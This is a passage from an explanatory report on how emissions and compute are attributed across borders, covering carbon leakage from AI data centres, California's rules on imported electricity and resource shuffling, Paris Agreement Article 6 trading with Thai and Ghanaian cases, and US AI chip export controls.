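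The modelling studies also partly support the objectors. Branger and Quirion found that border charges moved part of the cost of climate policy to countries outside the scheme. In the studies that reported global economic welfare, it fell slightly, although none of them counted the benefit of lower emissions.

EU governments sell the certificates, so they receive the money unless the exporting country has its own carbon price. Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026) explains that Türkiye published binding rules for a national trading system in August 2026. If Turkish steel producers pay for emissions at home, Türkiye collects money that would otherwise go to Europe. The European Commission also offers technical help to developing countries that want to introduce carbon pricing, but this help does not exempt their exports from the charge.

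### Do AI data centres move to avoid carbon prices?

CBAM does not cover services, so a European company can use a data centre abroad without paying for the emissions from the data centre's electricity. Data centres in the EU don't need allowances for their electricity, but power stations do, and they pass on part of the cost. In a report for the German Environment Agency completed in December 2024, Schmid and colleagues studied whether this difference in costs could cause leakage.

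They distinguished between sending computing jobs to an existing data centre abroad and building the next data centre there. For the first, they calculated an upper limit from the median of several published estimates of AI's electricity use, 43 terawatt-hours for 2024 and 304 for 2028, and an assumed share of the work that could move. For 2024 they assumed that training AI models and running them for users each took half the electricity, and that 60% of training and 40% of use could move, for a total of 21.5 terawatt-hours.

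The receiving data centres also need free chips. The researchers assumed that 20% of capacity was available because experts told them AI chips were at least 80% busy. This reduces the limit to 8.6 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 60.8 in 2028.

The report estimates movable electricity in 2028 at 138 terawatt-hours before applying the chip limit, but its stated assumptions give 120. The researchers seem to have swapped the shares for training and use. The final limit doesn't change, because free chips are scarcer than movable work, but the error affects the country figures. Germany's movable AI emissions in 2028 should be about 1.9 million tonnes, not 2.2 million.

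Schmid and colleagues expect actual leakage to be far below these limits. By their rough calculation, German data centres paid about €2 billion for electricity in 2022, of which about €220 million was due to the rise in ETS prices between 2018 and 2021. The same electricity would have cost about €750 million in the United States. The rise in carbon prices therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the gap, so companies that wanted cheaper power already had a much stronger reason to leave.

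Electricity is also a small part of the cost of developing an advanced AI model. The researchers cite an estimate of 6% for OpenAI's GPT-4, at American prices. An expert they interviewed said that customers of shared data centres did not relocate on a large scale even in response to Europe's energy crisis of 2022–2023. Companies were competing for scarce chips and grid connections, and data protection rules limited what some of them could send abroad.

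The report's evidence is indirect, however, because the researchers did not observe any company choosing a location and assumed what share of the work could move. They estimated where AI computing takes place from the locations of 22 large operators' data centres, assuming that each company's sites all used the same amount of electricity. By this estimate, the United States had 42% of the consumption, China 20% and the EU 16%. Most of this difference predates high European carbon prices. When Europeans use American data centres, the emissions are embodied in a traded service, but they count as leakage only if the carbon price caused the computing to move there.

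Schmid and colleagues think leakage could increase if the AI boom leaves many data centres with spare chips, because customers could then choose the cheapest location. They suggest extending CBAM to AI services but warn that the charge would be difficult to enforce and probably too small to offset America's cheaper electricity. The charge would also need a rule for how much of a model's training emissions to assign to each imported copy, because a model is trained once but can be copied any number of times.

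## California's cap on emissions from imported electricity

Since 2013, California's cap has covered emissions from electricity generated in other states and imported into California. Importers need the same allowances as the state's power stations and refineries, so a tonne released by a coal plant in Utah to supply Los Angeles leaves one fewer allowance for everyone else. Under the EU's import charge, importers instead buy separate certificates that do not come out of the limited supply of allowances under the EU's cap.

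California's Global Warming Solutions Act of 2006 aimed to return the state's emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. *Border Carbon Adjustments When Carbon Intensity Varies across Producers* (Fowlie, Petersen and Reguant, 2021) reports that when the act passed, imports supplied almost 18% of California's electricity but accounted for more than half of the greenhouse gas emissions from the state's electricity use. An imported megawatt-hour therefore caused, on average, more than four times the emissions of one generated in the state. Some Californian utilities owned shares in coal plants elsewhere or had long-term contracts with them.

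A cap on Californian plants alone would have missed most of these emissions and encouraged utilities to import more power, a form of carbon leakage. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman (2014), the act therefore required the California Air Resources Board to limit emissions from power consumed in the state, including imports.

### The first company to deliver the power

California can require a company that imports electricity from a power station in Utah to buy allowances, but it cannot require this of the power station itself. The California Air Resources Board's *Final Regulation Order*, whose rules took effect on 1 September 2026, calls the liable company the "first deliverer". For electricity generated in California, this is the owner or operator of the plant. For imports, it is the company that owns the electricity at its first point of delivery in the state, according to *California's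 cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu, 2022).

If a Los Angeles utility buys power at a plant in Utah and still owns it when it reaches California, the utility needs the allowances. If a trader brings the power in and then sells it to the utility, the trader needs them. Grid operators already use electronic tags that record where a delivery starts and ends, so the regulator can separate imports from power that only passes through California.

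Importers calculate the emissions they must cover as follows:

emissions to cover = unspecified imports + specified imports − exempt emissions − renewable adjustment − imports from linked systems

The last term covers power from places whose emissions trading systems California has formally linked to its own. Without a link, allowances could be required for a plant's emissions both where the plant is located and in California.

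### A named plant or a default figure

An import is "specified" if the importer can name the plant that generated it. The importer must either operate the plant, own the power or have a written contract for it, and the power must go directly to the California grid. The importer then uses that plant's emissions per MWh. The importer can also name certain suppliers that own or market a connected group of plants, such as a system of dams, and use the emissions per MWh for the whole group.

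All other imports are "unspecified" and are assigned a default of 0.428 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per MWh. Legal Planet's *UC Berkeley Report Demonstrates Need for Strict Resource Shuffling Rules* (2013) put the share of imports without an identified source at over half. At $17 an allowance, an importer of 1,000 MWh pays $17,000 for allowances if the power comes from a named coal plant that releases 1 tonne per MWh, about $7,300 if it is unspecified, and nothing if it comes from a named dam.

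The default emissions factor represents plants that raise or lower their output as demand changes, since these are most likely to run more when California buys more electricity. The California Air Resources Board's *Analysis of the Default Emissions Factor for the Reporting of Unspecified Electricity* (2026) explains that staff averaged the emissions of western plants that ran at less than 60% of their capacity in 2006–2008. Staff left out wind, solar and hydropower, plants with contracts that required them to run, and all coal plants.

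Staff repeated the calculation with data for 2017–2022 and got 0.440, which they considered too close to the current default of 0.428 to justify a change. But when they added coal plants and combined heat and power plants running below 60% of capacity, the result was 20% to 50% higher than the default, or roughly 0.51 to 0.64. The conclusion that the default is still accurate depends heavily on the assumption that coal plants do not respond to demand. In its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Regulation for the Mandatory Reporting* (2026), the Southern California Public Power Authority asked the regulator to publish the data behind its analysis.

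The renewable adjustment in the formula weakens the link between an importer's bill and the power it brings in. California requires utilities to buy a share of renewable electricity, and some of it comes from wind farms whose output never reaches the state. An importer with rights to that output can subtract 0.428 tonnes for each MWh if the matching renewable energy certificates count towards California's renewable target. A utility that had bought 1,000 MWh from a wind farm in Wyoming could therefore import 1,000 MWh of unspecified power and owe nothing for it. Power generated after 2026 must meet further conditions.

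### Swapping coal for hydropower

Suppose a Californian utility buys 100 MWh from an out-of-state coal plant that emits 1 tonne of CO2 per MWh, while a utility in a neighbouring state without a carbon price buys 100 MWh of hydropower. If the two utilities swap contracts, a practice known as resource shuffling, California's count falls from 100 tonnes to zero. The coal plant and the dam run as before, so the atmosphere still receives 100 tonnes, but the coal power now goes to a state where no cap applies to it.

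At $17 an allowance, the swap saves $1,700, about half the 2019 price of 100 MWh on the western wholesale market. The two utilities can share the saving, so both have a reason to agree to it.

Fortune's *Curbing emissions or doin' the resource shuffle* (2014) describes a less extreme swap, in which a Californian utility trades its coal contract for a Nevada utility's contract with a cleaner gas plant. This lowers California's count without bringing it to zero. Buying clean power can also reduce actual emissions, if California's demand leads someone to build a wind farm and the coal plant runs less as a result. The regulator therefore cannot simply ban utilities from replacing dirty imports with clean ones.

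### A ban that depends on motive

California banned resource shuffling from the start. According to Legal Planet's *The Trouble with Resource Shuffling* (2012), the original definition covered any "plan, scheme, or artifice" to receive credit for emission reductions that had not occurred. Importers had to attest that neither they nor their suppliers had done this. Members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity markets, worried that this vague rule would disrupt trade. Commissioner Philip Moeller warned that out-of-state suppliers might be less willing to sell to California if supplies were tight that summer, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's Hunger for Low-Carbon Power Could Hurt Other States*. California's regulator suspended enforcement until June 2014 and listed 13 kinds of transaction that did not count as shuffling and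 two that did.

The current rule defines shuffling as a first deliverer's plan to reduce its obligation by substituting lower-emission deliveries for higher-emission ones. It still lists 13 exemptions and two examples of prohibited shuffling. Several of the exemptions refer to California's emission standard for power plants, which predates the cap and bars utilities from signing new long-term contracts with most coal plants.

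| What a Californian utility does | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Transfers a long-term contract with a coal plant that fails the standard, to reduce its obligation | No |
| Ends a contract with a plant subject to the standard early, and has to buy other power | Yes |
| Lets a coal contract expire and buys hydropower | Yes |
| Buys hydropower for a few months because the carbon price makes it cheaper | Yes, unless linked to selling off power from a coal plant that fails the standard |

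The first two rows can describe the same event, in which the utility gives up its coal contract, the coal plant sells to someone else and California's count falls. To prove a violation, the regulator would have to show that the utility wanted to owe fewer allowances, and a utility can nearly always give another reason, such as repair costs or the expectation of stricter rules on coal. The fourth row covers ordinary short-term trading, where the rule allows the carbon price as a motive. Fowlie and colleagues say the original prohibition "proved impossible to implement".

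Danny Cullenward, a climate policy researcher, objected to the exemptions before they became law and examined them in several papers, including *Resource Shuffling and the California Carbon Market* (2013, with David Weiskopf). *California's carbon market is leaking*, an article in Grist, reports a calculation by Cullenward and a colleague that utilities could use the exemptions to leave six coal plants, causing 108 to 187 million tons of carbon dioxide to leak. That was about the expected size of the entire carbon market.

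This is an estimate of what the rules allowed, and the leak would be that large only if the plants kept running for other customers. But some utilities were already leaving. In *Leakage in California's Carbon Market*, Cullenward (2014) examined early trades and concluded that emissions had leaked on a large scale before the regulator finished changing the rules.

### How much of the cut was real

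By 2018 California's emissions were below the 2020 target. Fowlie and colleagues note that lower emissions from imported electricity account for more than half of the state's recorded reduction since 2006. If much of the decline from imports came from swapped contracts, California's progress was considerably smaller than its accounts show.

Fowlie and colleagues simulated the 2019 western electricity market, using hourly data on demand and generation and a carbon price of $17 a ton. Their model finds the cheapest way to meet demand, given the capacity of each plant and of the lines between four regions. They ran it with different rules for imports and compared the results with what actually happened that year.

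| Case | Western emissions (thousand tons an hour) | California's count (thousand tons an hour) | Imports as a share of California's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every western plant pays | 19.5 | 7.3 | 13% |
| Importers can name a plant or use 0.428 | 27.9 | 2.8 | 39% |
| All imports pay for 0.428 | 27.2 | 7.5 | 33% |
| Observed in 2019 | 25.5 | 4.6 | 28% |

The second row shows California's system without its rules against shuffling. Western emissions are the same as in a simulation where importers pay nothing, because in the model existing clean power goes to California and the rest of the West uses dirtier power. California's count is at its lowest in this row, although western emissions are 43% higher than when every plant pays.

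Real emissions in 2019 were 8% lower than the second row predicts, and California's count was much higher. Fowlie and colleagues suggest the detailed rules may have limited shuffling in practice. The model also leaves out some transmission limits and the cost of starting plants up or changing their output, which may also explain part of the gap.

Charging every import for 0.428 tonnes per megawatt-hour would have removed the reward for shuffling but reduced western emissions by only about 2%. A default above 0.7, closer to the emissions rate of the plants that respond to demand in the Rockies and the Southwest, would reduce them significantly. But it would also charge an out-of-state wind farm as if it burned fossil fuel, which could be unlawful discrimination, and would give individual exporters little reason to become cleaner.

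Lo Prete and colleagues compared a simulation with a statistical study of power plants' actual output. The simulation gave a leakage rate of 96% for 2013 and 83% for 2016. For the statistical study, they matched coal and gas plants in the western United States with plants on the eastern and Texas grids that had run at similar levels at the same times of day in 2009–2010. They then looked at how the western plants' output changed relative to that of their matches after California's cap began.

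The statistical results are consistent with leakage rates from 41% to 218% in 2013 and from 17% to 177% in 2016. Under the study's assumptions, some leakage occurred, but the ranges are too wide to show whether the cap reduced western emissions slightly, substantially or not at all. The matched plants also had different fuel prices and local policies, which the method can only partly correct for. Lo Prete and colleagues suggest making it harder for importers to claim the default emissions rate, which is cheaper for them than naming a coal plant as the source.

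Neither study estimates how much of California's recorded cut came from shuffling. Some of the fall in import emissions came from the renewable target and coal plant closures, which a leakage rate for the cap does not cover. The evidence is strong that shuffling was possible and profitable, and fairly good that some happened, but it does not support a single percentage.

### When a computer chooses the supplier

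In a swap of contracts, somebody decides which plant will supply California, but in the Western Energy Imbalance Market, software does. California's grid operator, CAISO, runs this real-time market for utilities in several states. The software selects plants to balance supply and demand and then designates some of their output as imports to California.

Suppose California needs an extra 100 MWh. An Oregon dam is already generating that much for local customers, and the software designates its output as the import because hydropower needs no allowances. An Oregon gas plant then generates more to supply those customers, emitting 40 tonnes. The dam's operator correctly reports zero emissions, and nobody has broken the rule against shuffling, but California's extra demand caused 40 tonnes of emissions that its cap does not cover.

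The regulator calls unreported emissions from these imports "outstanding emissions". It estimates them each year and cancels the same number of allowances, which lowers the cap to compensate. For the 2018 emissions, it cancelled allowances meant for 2022. Since April 2019 it has calculated a share of these emissions for each utility that buys through the market and set aside allowances to cover it. Under a 2018 rule text from the California Air Resources Board, a utility counted as a buyer if the market supplied any of its Californian demand in at least one five-minute interval of the year.

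This method corrects the total instead of identifying the plant behind each delivery. The correction was small when Fowlie and colleagues wrote, because the real-time market handled less than 5% of imports. It could grow now that the amended rules also cover CAISO's extended day-ahead market, in which utilities schedule power for the following day. That market compares the plants' output with an estimate of how they would otherwise have run. In 2026 comments, the Western Power Trading Forum, which represents power traders, complained that the regulator's proposed definition of capacity already committed elsewhere was much narrower than CAISO's. If the regulator and CAISO use different definitions, the same import could have two emission figures.

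### How companies report their electricity

Companies that publish their own emissions must also choose whether to count emissions from the plants that supplied the grid or the plants named in a contract. Most follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of voluntary accounting rules. The computer scientist David Patterson explains its two methods in a post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. The location-based method multiplies a company's electricity use by the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emissions of the sources from which the company bought power or certificates.

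Each MWh of renewable electricity creates one certificate, which the generator can sell separately from the power. A factory in West Virginia that used 100,000 MWh would report 84,000 tonnes under the location-based method, because the grid there releases about 840 kilograms per MWh. If it bought 100,000 certificates from wind farms elsewhere on the continent, it could report zero under the market-based method, even if the wind farms would have run anyway. California is stricter about specified imports because it requires delivery to its own grid, but its renewable adjustment resembles the factory's use of certificates.

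The two methods can give very different results. In 2023 Microsoft reported emissions of 8.1 million tonnes under the location-based method and 0.4 million under the market-based one. Certificates bought separately from the electricity covered 53% of its energy use. Amazon reported 15.7 million tonnes under the location-based method and 2.8 million under the market-based one.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is revising its rules, and one option would require companies to match their consumption with clean power from the same grid in the same hour. Patterson, an engineer at Google, calculates that the company's electricity in 2023 would have had emissions of 212 kilograms per MWh under this rule, compared with 135 under the market-based method and 366 under the location-based one. He recommends the change and cites studies which found that hourly, local matching speeds up the shift to clean electricity.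 Google had already adopted this kind of matching as a company goal. Under the rule, a factory could no longer count wind power generated a thousand miles away, but it could still sign a contract with an old dam on its own grid and leave the coal power to its neighbours.

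## Corresponding adjustments: preventing double counting when countries trade reductions

When a Californian utility transfers its coal contract to a neighbour, the emissions leave California's capped account and enter no other. Countries that trade emission reductions under the Paris Agreement are supposed to avoid this by changing both countries' accounts. The country that sells a reduction adds the tonnes back to its own account, and the country that uses it subtracts them. Negotiators call these paired entries corresponding adjustments.

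Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets countries cooperate to meet their climate pledges. Under Article 6.2, two or more governments set their own terms for transferring reductions. Under Article 6.4, a UN body approves projects and issues credits for them. According to the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, Article 6 does not itself create a market. The group says negotiators avoided words such as "credits" because some governments opposed markets on principle. The negotiators chose the term "internationally transferred mitigation outcomes", or ITMOs. One ITMO usually stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

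### Three ways to count one tonne twice

Suppose a company replaces diesel generators with solar panels and saves 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Double issuance happens if two crediting programmes each issue 1,000 units for that saving. Double use happens if one unit is used twice, for instance if a government counts it towards its pledge after an airline has already used it under CORSIA.

Double claiming happens when the buyer subtracts 1,000 tonnes from its account and the seller counts the same reduction. This can happen without any dishonesty, because the seller's generators burned less diesel and its national inventory is already 1,000 tonnes lower. It will stay lower unless the seller's government adds the tonnes back.

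Programmes can prevent double issuance by comparing project lists, and registries can prevent double use by giving every unit a serial number. Neither measure addresses double claiming, which is why Article 6 needs corresponding adjustments.

### The entries

Suppose the seller has a target of 100 million tonnes (Mt) and emits 95. It sells the spare 5 to a buyer that has a target of 50 and emits 55.

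| Million tonnes | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Actual emissions | 95 | 55 | 150 |
| Recorded, both adjust | 95 + 5 = 100 | 55 − 5 = 50 | 150 |
| Recorded, seller does not adjust | 95 | 55 − 5 = 50 | 145 |

With both entries, each country meets its target exactly and the recorded total equals the 150 Mt they emitted. If the seller leaves out its entry, the recorded total is 5 Mt too low. The seller also appears to be 5 Mt under its target, so it could let its emissions rise to 100 Mt. The two countries would then emit 155 Mt, record 150 Mt and both report meeting their targets.

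The inventory itself does not change. Governments calculate a separate figure, the emissions balance:

balance = emissions in the inventory + units first transferred − units used

The two entries can be made at different times. The seller adds the tonnes for the year the reduction took place, while the buyer subtracts them for the year it uses the units. If the buyer in the example has bought the 5 Mt but not yet used them, the accounts add up to 155 Mt, which is more than the two countries emitted. A delay by the buyer therefore temporarily overstates emissions but does no harm to the climate.

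A trade can raise emissions even when both countries record it correctly. Suppose the seller's target is 110 Mt, and it would emit 100 Mt without any climate policy. It sells 5 Mt of reductions that never happened, so it still emits 100 Mt but records 105 Mt, which meets its target. The buyer emits 55 Mt instead of cutting to 50 Mt, and records 50 Mt. Recorded and actual emissions both total 155 Mt, which is 5 Mt more than the two countries would have emitted without the trade.

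If the seller's target were 100 Mt, the same sale would push its balance to 105 Mt, and it would have to cut another 5 Mt to comply. With a target this strict, the seller bears the harm from a worthless unit, whereas a loose target shifts that harm to the climate.

### From authorisation to review

*Compliance with Article 6.2 reporting requirements* (2026) lists what a country needs before it can take part, including a recent national inventory, which is the starting point for the adjustments, and arrangements for authorising and tracking units.

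The host country, where the reduction takes place, first authorises someone else to use it. The Carbon Market Institute's *Article 6.2 Factsheet* (2024) explains that both governments must give authorisation before units can move from one registry to the other, although a seller may authorise its reductions before it has found a buyer, as Guyana has done with reductions from its forests. Authorisation commits the host to make the adjustment and report on the trade.

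The unit becomes an ITMO at its first transfer, and a registry records who holds it. Countries can run their own registries, as Switzerland does, or use the UN's. *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6* (UNFCCC, 2025) reports that 61 countries had expressed interest in the secretariat's registry services and that 38 of them would prefer a section of the international registry.

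Each country must then submit three kinds of report. An initial report describes the trading arrangement and the method of adjustment. An annual report, due by 15 April, lists authorisations, transfers and uses of the reductions. The third is a fuller account attached to the country's two-yearly transparency report, in which the country also applies the adjustments.

The secretariat checks the annual figures for inconsistencies, such as a transfer that the seller and the buyer report differently. The database meant to do this automatically was unfinished in late 2025, and the secretariat lacked the money to complete the reporting platform that would supply its data. Expert teams review the initial reports and the two-yearly accounts.

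Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns for stricter carbon market rules, points out in *A tick the box exercise?* (2026) that a government may authorise units as late as the day it transfers them, and may then wait until its next transparency report, up to two years later, to describe the arrangement publicly. By then the buyer may already have used the units.

### Electric buses in Bangkok

In December 2023, Thailand and Switzerland made the first transfer of emission reductions for use towards a climate pledge. The reductions come from Energy Absolute, a Thai company that runs more than 2,000 electric buses in and around Bangkok. The buyer is the KliK Foundation, which meets Swiss motor fuel importers' legal duty to offset part of the country's transport emissions. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported that the contract would transfer 500,000 units.

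| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 June 2022 | Energy Absolute and KliK sign the purchase agreement |
| 7 December 2023 | Thailand submits its initial report |
| December 2023 | Thailand and Switzerland complete the first transfer |
| October 2024 | UN experts review Thailand's report |
| April 2025 | Thailand files annual information for 2023 and 2024 |
| 2 April 2026 | The two governments approve new transfers for the buses' 2023 and 2024 reductions |
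| April 2026 | Both file annual information, and Thailand revises its earlier file |
| 31 December 2026 | Next transparency reports fall due |

The dates of the contract and transfers come from The Nation Thailand's *New ITMO issuances for NDC use* (2026), a press release in which the buyer and seller describe the programme. According to the release, the Swiss registry holds 49,717 units for 2023 and 2024, about a tenth of the expected total. Switzerland requires KliK to cancel 2% of its units to benefit the climate. If this requirement applies to the 49,717 units, Thailand will add about 1,000 tonnes to its account that no one else subtracts.

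Thailand has committed to add the transferred tonnes to its account, but the UN's records did not yet show this last step in June 2026. At that time, the UNFCCC listed two-yearly reports on these trades from only Guyana, Madagascar and Zimbabwe.

Calculating how many tonnes the electric buses saved requires an assumption about what would have run in their place. Suppose a diesel bus burns 20,000 litres a year and emits 54 tonnes, while an electric bus uses 70,000 kilowatt-hours from a grid that emits half a kilogram per kilowatt-hour. The electric bus causes 35 tonnes of emissions, saving 19. An auditor can check the distance driven and the electricity used, but however accurate those figures are, the sale saves nothing if the operator would have bought an electric bus anyway.

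Energy Absolute and KliK say that the carbon revenue makes the programme financially viable and that an independent verifier confirmed that the reductions were real. Carbon Market Watch describes units from the earliest Article 6.2 trades as low quality, citing research by Alliance Sud, a Swiss development policy organisation, on buses in Bangkok and cookstoves in Ghana. Both sides have an interest in the positions they take. A contract signed in 2022 shows that the company arranged the sale early, but not that it would have kept its diesel buses without the deal.

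The UN's experts did not settle the dispute, because they had no mandate to decide whether the buses had achieved the claimed reductions. They reviewed what Thailand reported. UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review under Article 6, paragraph 2* (2025) lists 15 points on which that information fell short of the requirements, including the explanations of how cautious the assumptions behind the reductions were and how the programme avoids a net increase in global emissions.

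If a quarter of the buses would have been electric anyway, about 12,400 of the 49,717 units would represent no reduction in emissions. Thailand must still add all 49,717 back to its emissions balance. Whether global emissions end up higher by those 12,400 tonnes therefore depends on how strict Thailand's own target is.

### Cookstoves in Ghana

Switzerland also completed a purchase of emission reductions from a cookstove project in Ghana in July 2025. Carbon Market Watch found that in April 2026 the UN platform had no information on the project, and only a Swiss government website described it. As of June 2026, the latest annual information from Ghana on the UNFCCC's list dated from April 2025, three months before the sale.

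Savings from cookstoves are harder to estimate than savings from buses because few families weigh their firewood. Project developers have to estimate how much wood a household used before and after receiving the stove, and how much of that wood would have grown back. UA.News' *COP31 draft decision calls for review of UN carbon market rules*, which relays reporting by Climate Home News, cites a 2024 study in *Nature Sustainability* suggesting that such projects had received about ten times as many credits as they should have. That figure covers cookstove projects generally, so the Swiss purchase may not have been inflated by the same factor.

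The accounting may go wrong even when the stoves work. Inventories count firewood as a loss of forest, so if a country has poor forest data, its inventory might not show that families are burning less. Its government would still have to add back the tonnes it sold.

### Targets that do not fit the entries

The example of 95 and 100 Mt assumes that both countries have a target in tonnes for the year in question. Many pledges set a target for a single year, usually 2030.

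Suppose a country has an emissions target only for 2030, and it sells 20 Mt of reductions made between 2021 and 2029 but none made in 2030. If it adjusted only for the reductions it sold from 2030, it would add nothing to the emissions counted against its target. The rules that governments adopted in Glasgow in 2021 allow two solutions. The country can set an emissions limit for each year and adjust each year's emissions by the amount it sold from that year. Or it can divide the 20 Mt by the ten years of its pledge and add the average, 2 Mt, to its 2030 emissions.

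Averaging is simpler but weaker. A buyer with a limit for the whole decade can subtract all 20 Mt from its emissions, while the seller adds only 2 Mt to its own in its target year. The other 18 Mt fall in years when the seller has no limit.

Some pledges are not in tonnes. A government that has promised to build 1,000 megawatts of solar power has no emissions total to adjust, so the rules call for converting its pledge into tonnes. A pledge to keep emissions 30% below a projection is also weak, because the target rises with the projection. If the projection for 2030 is raised from 500 Mt to 540 Mt, the target rises from 350 Mt to 378 Mt, and the extra 28 Mt could cover a large sale of reductions without any further cut.

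These difficulties have already appeared in practice. The reviewers questioned how Thailand converted its pledge into tonnes and its method of adjustment. In the first round of reviews, the UNFCCC listed the method for single-year and multi-year targets among the points that countries most often failed to explain clearly.

### When a government changes its mind

A host government could also withdraw an authorisation. If the seller in the worked example cancelled its entry after the buyer had used the units, the recorded total would drop from 150 back to 145.

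OECD/IEA's *The birth of an ITMO* (2022) treated later changes to an authorisation as an open question. In Baku in 2024, governments decided that such changes do not affect units that have already had their first transfer, unless the countries involved agreed otherwise beforehand. This protects a buyer holding units in its registry, but a buyer who has paid for a project and is still waiting for its first units has less protection and may have to rely on the contract.

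### Why a seller may regret the sale

Suppose a country has to cut its emissions by 5 Mt to meet its target. It could replace old lamps and cut 5 Mt at $10 a tonne, for $50 million. Its next cheapest option, closing a power station early, would cut another 5 Mt at $50 a tonne.

If the country sells the savings from the lamps to a foreign buyer at $20 a tonne, it receives $100 million, which is $50 million more than the lamps cost. But the adjustment means the savings no longer count towards its own target, so it must also close the power station for $250 million. Its net cost rises from $50 million to $200 million. The sale would be profitable only at a price above $50 a tonne, the cost of the replacement reduction.

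The seller may not bear that cost. In Bangkok, Energy Absolute receives KliK's money, while the Thai government has to add the tonnes to its national emissions account. A company would accept any price that covered its own costs, so the government's main protection is to refuse authorisation or charge a fee for it. Governments also have to judge how hard their future pledges will be to meet, because they submit new ones every five years and expect them to become stricter.

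Selling reductions can still make sense for a government. If it has no money to replace the lamps itself, it gives up nothing by selling the savings and may keep the lamps' benefits after the contract ends. It can also sell only its more expensive reductions, such as electric buses, and save the cheap ones for itself. At a UN dialogue in June 2025, some participants argued that access to cheaper reductions abroad also makes governments more willing to set ambitious targets. That would help the climate only if buyers raised their targets, because otherwise the trade just moves a cut from one country to another.

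### The market in late 2026

Governments have signed more than a hundred bilateral agreements under Article 6.2, according to Carbon Market Watch, but some are only statements of intent. By June 2026, 23 countries had submitted initial reports, in which Geoengineering Monitor's *Institutionalising Article 6* counts 47 trading arrangements. Most involve Japan, which was party to 30 of the 43 arrangements in April.

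The volume of units remains small. Carbon Pulse's *UNEP sees Article 6 supply wave building towards 2030* (2026) reports that two UN Environment Programme officials do not expect meaningful supply until closer to 2030. Fastmarkets' *Host country approvals narrow PACM pipeline* found that only 415 of the 1,512 projects seeking to move to Article 6.4 from an older UN scheme had their host country's approval by the 30 June 2026 deadline. China and India together withheld approval from nearly 1,000.

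By June 2026, reviewers had finished reviewing 13 initial reports and found inconsistencies in every one. The UNFCCC labels the inconsistencies in eight of the reports "significant", including every report reviewed so far from the second round, which the secretariat scheduled for December 2025. Many of the inconsistencies are missing explanations, so they do not prove that the 13 countries counted tonnes twice.

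The reviewers can recommend corrections but cannot impose them or penalise anyone. Carbon Market Watch adds that they are not allowed to judge the quality of the units or whether a country's information is credible, and that the extra material governments give them stays confidential. At the 2025 climate conference in Belém, some countries proposed a work programme to strengthen the reviews, but others kept it out of the final text. The reviewers have also been accused of applying the stricter norms of Article 6.4 to trades under Article 6.2, and a senior UN climate official defended them against this charge in Carbon Pulse's *SB64* (2026).

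The secretariat presented the first version of its international registry on 17 November 2026, at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya. Báo Mới's *COP31* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, explains that the registry can record when units are issued, transferred, used and cancelled. Countries will join in stages after a workshop in early 2027. Reporting tools and links to national registries will come in later versions, so the system cannot yet match a seller's entry in one registry with a buyer's in another.

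Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments failed to agree on the conference's main political text, the "Antalya pact". Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports that they did adopt 46 decisions, including some on Article 6. Much of the argument over carbon markets concerned Article 6.4. An early draft asked the mechanism's supervisory body to assess whether the combined effect of its cautious assumptions was to reduce the number of credits too much. Saudi Arabia, India and China were among the countries worried that the rules would block projects, while the EU, Switzerland and Senegal opposed lowering the standards. Governments are due to review the whole Article 6 rulebook in 2028.

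## United States chip controls: from where the chip is to who uses it

No treaty divides AI compute between countries, though researchers have proposed some. US export control law is the closest thing to an attribution rule in force, since it has to link each advanced AI chip to a country or company to determine whether its sale needs a licence. The early rules depended mainly on where a chip was shipped. Since November 2026, the rules have also depended on who rents the chip, anywhere outside the United States.

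The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends its authority to chips made in other countries with American technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that such a chip remains subject to American rules after a foreign company builds it into a server. The United States can therefore regulate a server in Malaysia that has never been in the United States and that no American owns.

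### Chips that stayed outside China

BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were getting chips through other countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

The 2023 rules also added a test based on headquarters. According to the regulation's text on the BIS website, chips going to countries where other buyers need no licence still require one if they are "for an entity" that is headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent company is based there. In June 2026 BIS confirmed that this requirement still applied worldwide, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

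A Chinese developer that wanted 10,000 H100s therefore needed a licence to import them or to own them in Malaysia, but it could apparently rent them from a Malaysian company that had bought them lawfully. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this gap to a shift in trade. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of America's most advanced AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. New data centres in the region sold much of their compute to Chinese customers. Smugglers probably took some of the chips too, and import figures can't separate those from the chips used in the data centres.

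### Country allocations and company limits

In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions that sorted countries into three groups.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that could receive chips without a licence, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS would normally refuse licence applications for China and the other embargoed countries, and would normally approve applications for all remaining countries, up to a limit for each.

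The limits were measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Exporters had to add up the TPP of their shipments separately for each country, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence.

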